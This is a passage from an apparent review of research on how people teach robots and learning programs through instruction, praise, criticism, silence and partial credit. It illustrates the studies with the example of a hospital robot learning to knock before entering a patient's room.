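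A follow-up experiment offers evidence on whether this kind of adjustment helps. Another 148 people each taught one of three learning programs in the same game. The same programs also learned from recorded lessons that teachers in the first experiment had given to human learners. Averaged over the ten levels, live teaching was not reliably better than the recordings. But the programs improved more from level to level with a live teacher (p = 0.02), which Sumers and colleagues attribute to teachers fitting their feedback to what the learner was doing. The best of the three programs reached 42.8 percent of the maximum score with live teachers and 38.2 percent with recordings, compared with 44.3 percent for human learners.

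This modest result is one of the few about the benefit of adapting rather than whether people adapt. The live teachers came from a different recruitment site and may have differed from the first group in ways unrelated to whom they were teaching.

The kinds of message weren't equally useful. In a further test, the best of these programs learned from one kind at a time and then played a hundred new levels. It averaged 58.2 percent of the maximum with descriptions, 50.4 with evaluations and 31.7 with imperative feedback. The teachers had rarely used imperative feedback, which taught this program least. The ranking could be quite different on a ward, where situations recur.

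### What people say they would do

People had even more freedom in *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), because no robot had to understand them. Thirty-four viewers watched videos of two simulated robots learning. A cleaning robot had to find patches of dirt without bumping into vases, and a robot arm had to push a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it. After the early, middle and late part of each video, the viewers wrote down how they would help the robot learn the task better, giving 204 answers in total. Both robots had already finished learning by trial and error, so the answers could not affect them.

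Hilpert and colleagues found five kinds of signal in the answers: evaluation, corrective advice, demonstration, information about the task or the surroundings, and deliberately holding back. The first two are close to the options Chi and Malle offered. Chi and Malle did not offer the other three, though a nurse could use any of them at Ms. Jones's door.

Many viewers went further and proposed changing the robot or the task. Hilpert and colleagues call the first group engineers and the second designers, to distinguish them from coaches, who would guide the robot as it worked. An engineer would add a sensor or fit the arm with a gripper. One designer wrote "i wouldnt have that many vases". A nurse who thinks like a designer might schedule the robot's rounds for when patients' doors are open. This would prevent some rude entrances into Ms. Jones's room, but the robot still wouldn't have learned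 to knock, and it would make a mistake the first time it found a door closed.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the engineers and designers. The question put no limit on what people could suggest, so they could easily wish for a better sensor, but few nurses could have one installed on a ward. The study was also small. One researcher did most of the coding, with colleagues reviewing it, and the categories often overlap within a single sentence. Hilpert and colleagues regard the study as exploratory.

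The most useful comparison with Chi and Malle may be in what prompted people to step in. Some viewers reacted to a single odd event ("it sometimes moved dramatically horizontally"), and others to a persistent pattern. Some judged the robot against the task, and others against its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot"). These differences are close to Chi and Malle's distinction between the robot's latest action and its accumulated progress. Because the two studies used very different methods, their agreement is some reason to treat latest action and accumulated progress as separate influences on how people teach.

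Some viewers offered unprompted advice meant to prevent mistakes. This suggests that the choice also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the robot is about to take a lunch tray into an isolation room, the nurse will stop it rather than let it go in and evaluate afterward. In Chi and Malle's experiments the robot only proposed its actions, so people could safely hear a terrible idea and reject it. When a robot acts without announcing its plans, people have much less opportunity to rely on evaluation if the stakes are high.

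Hilpert and colleagues also object more generally to interactive experiments. They argue that when a robot handles feedback badly, people start to compensate, and researchers record the compensation instead of how people would naturally teach. This seems less damaging to Chi and Malle, who set out to study how people respond to the robot's performance, than to some others. Nurses will always be teaching a particular robot with particular faults. Also, what people write about a video isn't necessarily what they would do with a robot in front of them. But the objection does apply to the proportions. If most participants instruct in 40 percent of rounds, for example, that depends on the robot's script as well as on the people, and a slower robot might have drawn more instructions from them.

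Hilpert and colleagues suggest that people coach a robot until it stops improving, and only then change the task or the robot. They connect this with earlier research in which people tended to evaluate first and demonstrate later. This seems at first to contradict the chat game, where people sent the more informative messages first.

Both orders would follow if people give more information when the learner is doing badly. They start by explaining and end by praising when the learner improves, but start with quick comments and move on to more laborious help when it stays stuck. The reversal on the sixth level also fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, an interface shouldn't limit instructions to the first few rounds, because a teacher whose robot gets worse later will want to use them again.

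### How much human tutors adapt

*What Do Human Tutors Do?* by VanLehn reviews research on adults who tutor one student at a time in a subject they know well, to explore how people might teach robots and software agents. These tutors adapt to their students in a fairly coarse way, although people often assume that a good teacher continually tailors her teaching to the pupil, and might expect the same of people who teach robots.

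Tutors usually follow a pattern called *model-scaffold-fade*. While the student can't solve a problem, the tutor solves it and explains each step. Once the student has some competence, the tutor lets her try and helps with prompts, hints and comments on whether a step is right. Then the tutor gradually withdraws this help, often starting with the prompts. Tutors can often tell within a few minutes how much help a student needs. In norm teaching, the equivalent is to instruct first, then evaluate, then give no feedback. Given this pattern and the chat game, it is reasonable to guess that Chi and Malle's participants also moved from instructing to evaluating as the robot improved.

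VanLehn reports that tutors rarely ask questions that would uncover a student's misconception. When researchers told tutors what the misconception was, they typically didn't change their teaching or become more effective. Telling them which pieces of correct knowledge the student still lacked did help. In one study, tutors who worked with the same student for an extended period were no more effective than tutors who rotated. Tutors also tend to work through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard, and they move on after two or three correct answers.

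All three influences Chi and Malle found are compatible with this coarse kind of adaptation. To respond to them, a teacher needs to know whether the task is hard, whether the last proposal was right and roughly how many of the earlier ones were. She doesn't need to know why the robot went wrong. If it keeps mistaking patients' rooms for store cupboards, she may repeat "knock and wait" at one door after another without discovering the cause.

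VanLehn notes that these findings describe what tutors usually do, and that tutors can do more. In one study, tutors used more sophisticated methods when asked to help students with an invention task. It's also possible that coarse adaptation is enough. Compared with no tutoring, human tutors raise students' performance by about 0.75 standard deviations, and computer tutors that give hints and feedback after each step raise it by roughly the same amount. When a student makes an error, the tutor often just teaches the correct version again. This seems to be enough for most students, who presumably sort out some of the confusion themselves. A robot might not, and VanLehn suggests that it may have to invent its own test cases to find out what went wrong.

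Tutors also blur the line between instructing and evaluating. In one study they directly acknowledged only 24 percent of students' errors, but in another they followed up 95 percent of the errors that students hadn't caught themselves. So they react to nearly every mistake, but often with a pause, a hint or a question, which lets the student correct herself and save face. They are especially indirect when the error seems to come from a misunderstanding rather than a slip. Similarly, a nurse who asks a robot "Are you sure you want to go in?" is partly criticising its plan and partly hinting at what to do instead. A participant choosing between two options on a screen makes clear which she means, but a robot has to infer this from ordinary speech and may miss the criticism.

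Teaching experience also affects how much people instruct. Novice tutors explain more than experts, who let the student do as much of the work as possible. Novices also sometimes prompt too much, and then their students make fewer errors but learn less. Most nurses know the ward's norms well but have never trained a robot, so they may keep instructing for longer than is useful. If a nurse always tells the robot to knock, she can't see whether it would knock without being told, and she may first find out when she leaves it alone on the night shift.

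## What praise, criticism and silence mean to the teacher

When the nurse says "good" after the robot knocks at Ms. Jones's door, the robot can treat the praise as a reward and try to collect as much of it as possible, or as a message that knocking was the right thing to do at that door. Many programs that learn from people treat praise as a reward, because they can then use the teacher's responses as if they came from a reward function. Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman and colleagues ran a series of experiments to test whether people's praise and criticism would work as rewards, and found that they mostly wouldn't.

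The learners in these experiments were cartoon dogs and a cartoon child. The other studies in this section used another cartoon dog, a simulated kitchen robot and a robot playing cards. None of the studies had people teach norms to a robot, so it would take a separate argument to show that the results apply to norms.

### Reward or message

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. If she treats his praise only as a reward, she shares to get more of it and has no reason to continue once he leaves the room. If she treats it as a message, she concludes that sharing is worth doing, either because it leads to something she already wants, such as friends, or for its own sake. She can then keep sharing when he is away. She may also infer things he never praised, such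 as that she should make sure the other child enjoys the toy.

A robot that learns norms also needs to follow them without praise. If it knocks only to earn praise, it has no reason to knock during the night shift, when nobody is there to give any.

In Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), the two kinds of learner have precise definitions. A reward-maximising learner gives each action a value:

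Q(s, a) = f + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f is the feedback the learner gets now for action a in state s, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback it can get at later steps if it chooses the best actions from then on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts toward Q. The learner picks the action with the highest Q.

A learner that treats feedback as a message asks instead which policy the teacher is trying to teach. It starts with a belief P(π\*) about how likely each candidate policy π\* is, and updates it after each response:

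P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

In this formula, the numbers count the responses so far, and each factor is the probability that a teacher with target π\* would have responded that way. In the simplest version, the teacher praises actions that match her target and criticises the rest. A tenth "good" for knocking makes this learner surer that knocking is right, but gives it no reason to look for more doors to knock on, because it doesn't add up its praise.

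The two learners often behave the same way. If the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, both will choose the action that earned praise. Experiments in which a robot proposes one action at a time, as in Chi and Malle's work on norms, therefore can't easily show which kind of learner the teacher has in mind. The two learners behave differently when a task takes several steps and the learner can return to where it started.

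### A loop that pays

Suppose a teacher wants a dog to walk along a path to a house. She gives it −1 for stepping off the path and +2 for stepping back on, so each trip off and back earns the dog +1. Because entering the house ends the lesson and the rewards, a reward-maximising dog with enough time will never go in. Ho and colleagues call such a pattern a *positive reward cycle*. A dog that treated the feedback as a message would learn that stepping off is wrong and stepping back is right, as the teacher intended.

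How tempting the loop is depends on γ, the weight the dog gives to future rewards. One loop is worth −1 + 2γ, because the reward comes a step after the punishment. With γ = 0.9 that is +0.8, and looping forever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 4.2. The dog will go inside only if the teacher offers more than that for entering the house. With γ below 0.5, the loop isn't worth starting. Designers can prevent loops by making the learner short-sighted, but Ho and colleagues note that such a learner can't usefully apply what it has learned to later actions.

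The same thing could happen on a ward. Suppose the robot enters Ms. Jones's room unannounced, and the nurse says "that was rude". The robot backs out and apologises, and the nurse is pleased and praises it warmly. If the praise outweighs the criticism, a reward-maximising robot should enter unannounced again so that it can apologise again.

A teacher can add rewards without creating loops by giving each situation a fixed score and rewarding only changes in the score. If being on the path is worth 2 and being off it is worth 0, then stepping off earns −2 and stepping back on earns +2, so the loop earns nothing. (This ignores γ, which the full formula includes.) Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews this method in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which guarantees that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged as long as the scores stay fixed. A nurse would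 find it hard to match every "good" with an equally strong criticism and keep her standards the same all week.

### How often teachers created loops

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people recruited online to help train 24 cartoon dogs to follow a garden path to a house and stay out of the flowerbeds. The garden was a grid of nine tiles, with the path running up the left side and along the top to the house. Each dog took one step, and together the 24 steps covered every possible move. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

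The researchers then added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that followed the path for three steps and returned to the start through the garden. The loop earned a dog +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. Only one person taught in the way that would suit a reward-maximising dog.

When asked, 35 of the 39 participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. This suggests that most did not think the scoldings in a loop would hurt a dog more than the praise would please it. Ho and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2019 using each person's own judgements of this kind, and again found that 36 of 39 created at least one loop. They also tested 80 more people, half with a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half with a purely verbal one. They found no detectable difference, as 36 of 40 people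 created loops with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one. This is useful for robots because people would mostly give them verbal feedback.

Judging 24 separate dogs is an odd way to teach, so in a second experiment 37 people taught one dog over eight "days". The dog followed a script and improved regardless of their feedback, though none rated it as completely unresponsive. On the last day it walked the six-step loop, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total, though the average was down to +0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the average total was no longer distinguishable from zero. Teachers reward a competent learner less, which lowers the loop's total, but they still gave some praise for the steps along the way.

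A scripted dog can't exploit a loop, so these teachers never saw what happens when a learner does. The 2019 paper therefore includes three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner did learn from their feedback. Each person taught one of six programs: four that maximised reward in different ways, and two that treated feedback as a message about the target policy.

Teachers got all six kinds of learner to stay on the path most of the time, but had much more success getting the ones that interpreted feedback as a message to finish the task. Learners that maximised reward tended to collect praise along the path without finishing. Those that planned ahead were better at maximising reward, which made them harder to teach than those that learned slowly by trial and error.

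Teachers could have corrected this by giving less praise for steps along the path, but there was no sign that they gave less to reward-maximising learners than to the others. In the first of the three experiments, they even gave slightly more to the programs that planned ahead. All six programs learned the task from a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished garden tiles and backward steps, but people didn't teach this way.

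It's less clear what the teachers intended. A teacher who creates a loop may mean her praise as a message, or she may mean it as a reward and be bad at designing rewards. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create loops by mistake. People may have kept praising a looping dog because they meant the praise as a message, or because they couldn't tell what was going wrong. They had at most a hundred responses in which to find out, and nobody told them how the dog learned. The distinction may not matter much to someone building a robot, because a robot that maximises praise will learn the wrong thing in both cases.

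### What "good" refers to

A robot that treats praise as a message still has to work out what it means. In the experiment with 24 dogs, most people fell into two groups of similar size. One group praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other praised any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. Ho and colleagues call the second approach *state training*. Most people in this group had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it.

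Some teachers seem to have been saying what was allowed, while others were saying what the dog should do next. This difference matters for norms because permitting an action does not require it. If a robot waits in the corridor and the nurse says "good", she may mean that it should be waiting there now, or only that the corridor is a fine place for a robot. A robot that confuses the two will treat every permitted action as required.

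Praise can also refer to something that hasn't happened yet. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train a simulated kitchen robot with rewards. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) reports that these people gave rewards in anticipation of good actions instead of responding to what the robot had just done. Similarly, a nurse might say "good, good" as the robot slows down near Ms. Jones's door, hoping that it will knock. A robot that credits praise to its latest action will learn that slowing down near doors is right, and it will have been praised even if it then enters without knocking. Thomaz and Breazeal later redesigned their interface with such guidance in mind.

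The meaning of praise also depends on what the learner thinks the teacher knows. Ho and colleagues describe research by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others in which people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when they thought the teacher didn't know their ability. When they thought the teacher did know it, this reversed. Praise for something easy suggests low expectations, so most nurses would be puzzled or offended if a colleague congratulated them on knocking. Criticism suggests that the teacher thought the learner could do better. In the formula for the message-reading learner, feedback depends only on whether the action was correct, though Ho and colleagues suggest one could add the teacher's belief about the learner's competence.

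### What silence means

Teachers often don't respond to what a learner does. Loftin and colleagues classify trainers by when they give feedback. *Balanced* trainers usually praise correct actions and punish incorrect ones. *Reward-focused* trainers praise correct actions but mostly don't respond to mistakes, while *punishment-focused* trainers punish mistakes but mostly don't respond to correct actions. *Inactive* trainers rarely respond to either.

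Suppose the robot knocks at Ms. Jones's door, waits for an answer and goes in, and the nurse says nothing. If the nurse usually says "good" when the robot gets something right, her silence suggests that it did something wrong, perhaps because Ms. Jones was asleep. If the nurse usually speaks only to criticise, the same silence means that everything is fine.

Loftin and colleagues express this with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action she considers correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one she considers incorrect with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

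- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was correct
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was incorrect.

The table below uses invented values. Each nurse misjudges one action in ten, and the robot starts with a 50% probability that its action was right.

| The nurse's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Chance that silence means "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 82% | 82% |
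| Mostly criticises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 18% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The robot can safely ignore the third nurse's silence, which carries no information. Ignoring silence from the first two nurses wastes information, but interpreting it by assuming the wrong habit is worse.

In two online studies, Loftin and colleagues asked university students and amateur dog trainers to teach a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a cornfield by running towards the correct edge. They classed 125 trainers as reward-focused, 93 as balanced, 6 as punishment-focused and 3 as inactive. These figures add up to 227, but the studies had only 169 users, so some people were probably counted more than once, perhaps because they trained several dogs. Even so, trainers who left mistakes unpunished far outnumbered those who left successes unpraised.

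People don't always prefer praise. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with 24 dogs, rewards and punishments balanced almost exactly, with an average response of −0.03. The slider in that experiment started at "doing nothing", and people had to respond to every step before they could continue, whereas Loftin's trainers could let a mistake go by without responding.

The cartoon dog learned better when its program treated feedback as a message from the trainer. In the first study, a program of this kind learned the task perfectly in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two programs that treated feedback as a number. One of those two ignored silence. The other counted it as a reward of zero, so an action that had earned praise gradually lost its value if the trainer later stopped commenting.

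The program in the first study used fixed assumptions about the trainer's habits, while an improved version in the second study inferred those habits during training. Once it knew from explicit feedback which action was right for one rat, it could look back at when the trainer had given feedback and when she had stayed silent, and apply what it learned about her habits to the other rats. The improved version learned the task perfectly in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for the version with fixed assumptions. Users decided when to stop, and many never finished training a single dog, so the percentages partly reflect how long users were willing to continue.

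A ward robot could do the same at first with a few norms it is sure about. If it knows it must knock, and the nurse says nothing the ten times it does, it can infer that she doesn't bother to praise. But she may have been out of earshot. The formulas assume that the trainer sees every action, so a robot that uses them should count silence only when it has reason to think somebody was watching.

### How teachers score a near miss

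A teacher who gives scores instead of "good" and "no" can give partial credit, and people differ in what they give it for. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The player looks for three cards among the twelve on the board that form a "set", which means that each feature (number, shape, colour and fill) is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. Each board in the study contained exactly one set.

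The robot followed a script, so everyone saw the same mistakes. It could be partly right in two ways. It might pick one or two cards that belonged to the solution, or it might pick three cards that met the rule for some features but not for all four. Suppose one teacher gives credit only for cards and another only for features. With invented but plausible scoring formulas, they would judge two of the robot's mistakes like this:

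| The robot's choice | Credit for cards (1 + 3 per card) | Credit for features (1 + 2.25 per feature) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards from the solution, no feature right | 7 | 1 |
| No card from the solution, three features right | 1 | 7.75 |
| The correct set | 10 | 10 |

Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to each participant's scores, and on average it explained 84 percent of the variation. Nine people gave credit only for cards, seven only for features and 20 for both. A factor counted only if its effect was statistically significant, so some of the 16 people who seemed to use one factor may have given the other a little weight. Everyone gave some partial credit, and they nearly always gave a correct set full marks.

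The robot didn't learn during the sessions. Afterwards, the researchers used each person's formula to score ten million simulated choices on smaller, eight-card boards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. When they tested the networks on a thousand new boards, the networks found the set 62.9 percent of the time on average, with a range from 3.2 to 100 percent. People who knew more about machine learning, AI or the game did not have significantly better formulas, though with 36 people the study could detect only a large difference.

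This spread probably arises because some formulas are harder to learn than others. A network can count features from the three chosen cards alone, but to count cards from the solution it first has to find the solution, which is the skill it is supposed to be learning. Different right answers don't explain the spread, because any formula that gives credit for cards, features or both gives the correct set the highest score. Inconsistency doesn't explain it either, because the simulated scores followed the formulas exactly.

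### What should carry over to norms

Nobody's feelings are at stake in a maze or a card game, but the third of Ho and colleagues' experiments with real learning programs came closer to teaching a norm than the others. The learner was presented as a four-year-old called Alex who liked to play in the mud, and the 180 participants used praise and scolding to teach him to reach the bathroom by walking on the wooden floor and not on the white carpet. Keeping muddy feet off the carpet is a modest household norm. People again had more success with the programs that treated feedback as a message, and again didn't reduce their praise when a program exploited it.

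The reward-maximising versions of Alex, however, mostly learned to keep off the carpet but did not reliably get to the bathroom. So if a ward robot treated praise as a reward, its task might suffer more than the norms. It could keep earning praise for behaving well in the corridor while Ms. Jones waited for her medication. Malle and colleagues' proposal to penalise violations without rewarding compliance would prevent this, but it would also discard whatever the nurse means by her praise.

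The message reading probably suits norms at least as well as mazes, because people who criticise a rude entrance usually want the offender to understand what was wrong with it. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed they understood the punishment as a message. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. Both findings concern punishment between people, and a nurse may not expect a robot to understand much. But participants in the garden experiments treated dogs as if they would understand the message, so she will probably treat a robot the same way.

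The habits that Loftin and colleagues observed are less likely to carry over to a hospital ward. Their trainers had agreed to give a lesson, and each rat had exactly one correct response. On a ward, most of what the robot does is neither required nor forbidden, so silence may just mean that an action is permitted. Since people rarely praise one another for following everyday norms, a nurse may well comment only on violations, which very few of the dog trainers did. A robot that started out assuming nurses give feedback like the dog trainers would interpret an ordinary quiet shift as a long series of mistakes. It should instead learn each teacher's habits, perhaps separately for lessons and normal work, since a nurse who praises freely during lessons may say nothing during normal work.

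Teachers will almost certainly differ in how they give partial credit for following norms. Georgiou and colleagues acknowledge that the details of Set may not generalise, and there is no reason to expect the same gap between the best and worst teachers. If the robot knocks but rolls in without waiting, one nurse may give it half marks because it did one of the two things the norm requires. Another may give it none because Ms. Jones was still caught by surprise. If the robot pools their scores, it may conclude that the nurses disagree about whether to wait, when they only disagree about how much credit to give for knocking without waiting.

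## How feedback changes as the learner improves or fails

Feedback is *policy-dependent* when it reflects how the learner usually behaves as well as the action the teacher is judging. Suppose the robot has been entering patients' rooms unannounced all week. On Friday it knocks at Ms. Jones's door but goes in without waiting for an answer. The nurse may well say "good", because this is the best it has done so far. A month later, when the robot normally knocks and waits, the nurse will probably reprimand it for the same entrance. Nearly all the evidence for policy-dependent feedback comes from teaching things other than norms.

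### Judging an action against the learner's usual behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, suggest that people's praise and criticism roughly follow what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then continuing as usual. V(s) is the average of these values in s, weighted by how often the learner currently chooses each action. An action's advantage is positive if its value is above this average and negative if it is below.

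In a single-step version of the task at Ms. Jones's door, knocking and waiting might be worth 10, knocking and entering at once 6, and entering unannounced 0. A robot that enters unannounced 80 percent of the time and knocks and enters the other 20 percent averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so knocking and entering receives feedback of 6 − 1.2 = +4.8. Once the robot knocks and waits 80 percent of the time and knocks and enters the other 20 percent, its average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and knocking and entering receives feedback of 6 − 9.2 = −3.2.

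| Action | Value | Feedback early on (average 1.2) | Feedback later (average 9.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and wait | 10 | +8.8 | +0.8 |
| Knock and enter at once | 6 | +4.8 | −3.2 |
| Enter unannounced | 0 | −1.2 | −9.2 |

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback like this lets people use three strategies familiar to animal trainers. In *policy shaping*, the teacher praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement and criticises it once it no longer is, as with knocking and entering. With *diminishing returns*, praise for the right action fades as the robot adopts it, and would reach zero if the robot knocked and waited every time. The nurse can then stop giving feedback without telling the robot that training has ended. With *differential feedback*, the teacher gives stronger praise for bigger improvements, so the early robot gets +8.8 for waiting and +4.8 for knocking and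 entering.

The bottom row of the table is harder to accept for a norm. The penalty for entering unannounced is only 1.2 while the robot does so most of the time, but 9.2 once it rarely does. Ms. Jones is just as startled either way, so it would be odd to treat a rude entrance as minor because the robot makes them often, though a nurse might well be more shocked by a lapse from a well-behaved robot.

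### The experiment with good and bad dogs

To test whether people judge this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each person that earlier training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided the green but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

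Each dog followed a script for three runs. In the first two it behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the alright dog's detour. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) through zero ("do nothing") to 50 (praise and treats). The measure was their feedback on the first step of the third run, which was the same for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean response | Median | Standard deviation |
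|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when the dog had previously been bad and to punish it when the dog had been alright or good. Feedback in the bad condition differed clearly from feedback in each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other. The positive response to the bad dog was fairly weak, though significant in a one-sided test (p < 0.05). The paper doesn't include the number of participants.

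This is good evidence against fixed feedback but weaker evidence for the advantage formula. If a dog always takes the detour, the detour is its average behavior and has zero advantage. But people punished the alright dog at least as much as the good one. Perhaps they also held the dog to a fixed standard and relaxed it only for a dog that had been trampling the green, or they may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored two runs of criticism.

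The labels are another complication, because participants who saw bad behaviour had also heard that their dog was bad, and people may go easier on any learner they believe to be weak. This might make no practical difference for a nurse, since she also hears from colleagues how the robot has been doing. But it is unclear whether she would lower her standard because of what she had seen the robot do or because of its reputation.

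There seems to be no direct replication. The 2024 framework *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* treats it as established that people adapt their feedback to the policy they observe, and recommends recording feedback throughout training so that designers can detect such changes.

Another possible explanation is that people are inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reached this conclusion after 50 evaluators gave real-time feedback to agents playing bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, and often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different moments. Policy-dependent teachers would also score the same behaviour differently over time, but probably not within a single run, where much of this variation occurred and the learner's habits had little time to change. But random inconsistency can't explain why the bad dog got kinder treatment than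 the other two. Both are probably real, so a robot that is told "good" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday for the same entrance should consider whether its own behaviour changed in between.

### Why feedback dwindles

Trainers also give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues cite three earlier studies that observed this, and suggest that the learner may need less feedback or the trainer may be tired. In one of the three, *How Humans Teach Agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), students trained a program to play Tetris. They pressed one key to reward the program's latest placement of a block and another to punish it, and could press repeatedly for emphasis.

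Knox and colleagues suspected that teachers would give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well, and that this might harm its learning. They told 27 students that the program was learning from them and 30 others that they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback equally often and produced equally good players, and the data favoured "no difference" over a difference by more than four to one. So feedback seems to dwindle whether or not people believe they are teaching. The instructions may have hidden a difference, though. The researchers had told people to press a key if the program made a good or bad move, which left little room to decide that a move needed no comment. In their next experiment, they told people to respond only if they felt it was necessary.

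If people stop giving feedback because the learner is doing well, they should start again when it gets worse. Knox and colleagues tested this with three groups of trainers. In the first, the program was designed to become more likely to choose moves it rated as poor whenever its trainer had recently given little feedback. In the second, the program misbehaved on a schedule copied from someone else's session, so it misbehaved as much but not in response to its own trainer. In the third, the program always chose the move it rated highest.

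Among all 79 trainers, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. But misbehaviour can only stand out if the program otherwise plays well, and 23 of the programs still cleared at most one line per game near the end of training. When Knox and colleagues kept only successful trainers and their matched partners, which left 36 people, those with the responsive misbehaver gave somewhat more feedback than those with the well-behaved program. This is the direction expected if feedback depends on the learner's policy, but the difference was marginal (p < 0.1), and selecting trainers by how well they did makes it harder to trust.

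The two misbehaving programs also learned less, and over the full sample both ended up clearing significantly fewer lines than the well-behaved program. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves may have helped a program tell bad moves from mediocre ones, whereas it needed to tell the best from the second best. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and taught worse. Misbehaving to get feedback would be a poor tactic for a ward robot anyway, because it would have to be rude to patients to get the nurse's attention.

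In both experiments, people gave more reward than punishment. This doesn't quite fit the advantage formula, because feedback that follows it exactly averages zero over the learner's actions. For example, the early robot at Ms. Jones's door gets −1.2 in 80 percent of cases and +4.8 in 20 percent, which cancel out. Trainers might still give more praise overall if the learner improves faster than they realize, so that it keeps doing better than they expect. They may also like to be encouraging.

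When praise fades, for whatever reason, a learner that treats each "good" as a fixed score will wrongly conclude that knocking matters less. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learning rule called COACH to avoid this mistake. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback follows the advantage formula.

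### How people respond to a robot's mistakes

The studies so far measured how much praise or criticism people give. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, looked at what else changes after an error. Sixty-two people watched six videos, about 20 seconds each, of a robot arm making a salad. In two videos, the robot added the right ingredient. In the other four, it spilled onions outside the bowl, failed to grasp the cup of tomatoes, poured from an empty cup, or added dishwasher pods.

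After each video, people had to give the robot at least one piece of feedback and mark which stretch of the video it applied to. Thirty-two of them chose either a judgement ("good" or "bad") or an instruction from a short list of movements, such as "move forward" or "open gripper". The other 30 typed whatever they liked.

| | Choosing from a menu | Typing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of video marked after an error | Shorter (p < 0.001), and shorter still for worse errors | Shorter, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.043) |
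| Detail of feedback after an error | More instructions, fewer judgements (p < 0.001) | Longer messages (p < 0.001) |
| Time spent after an error | Longer (p < 0.001), and longer still for worse errors | No detectable difference (p = 0.67) |

People evidently give more specific feedback when something goes wrong. After errors, the menu group switched to instructions and took longer. The switch alone could explain the delay, because picking a movement from a list of seven probably takes longer than clicking "bad". People who typed freely showed no delay, which fits this explanation.

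The switch to instructions matches Chi and Malle's finding, reported by Huang and colleagues, that people teaching norms to social agents gave instructions less often as the agents made fewer inappropriate responses. This suggests that Chi and Malle's participants moved towards evaluation as the agents improved, as they would if they gave instructions mainly to correct mistakes.

The dishwasher pod error is the best guide to how people might give feedback on a ward. Viewers rated it the worst of the four errors, at 4.3 on a scale where 5 means very poor, yet they used plain judgements more often for it than for the others. One participant explained that the robot's problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept", so a series of movements wouldn't teach it. A robot that enters Ms. Jones's room unannounced has the same kind of problem, because it can drive well but hasn't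 learned that a closed door means anything. If the interface offers only movement commands such as "stop" and "turn left", the nurse may have nothing to click except "bad", and the most serious violations would then get the least informative feedback. She would be more likely to give an instruction if "knock and wait" were an option.

People who typed freely could avoid this problem. One wrote, "Dishwasher pods do not belong in this salad". Huang and colleagues count such messages as incomplete because they report an error without saying when it happened or how to fix it. But when the robot is learning a norm, such a message comes close to stating the prohibition itself, which the robot could apply to many salads. Other people encouraged the robot after it failed ("you'll get it next time"). If the robot took this as praise for missing the cup, it would learn that missing was correct.

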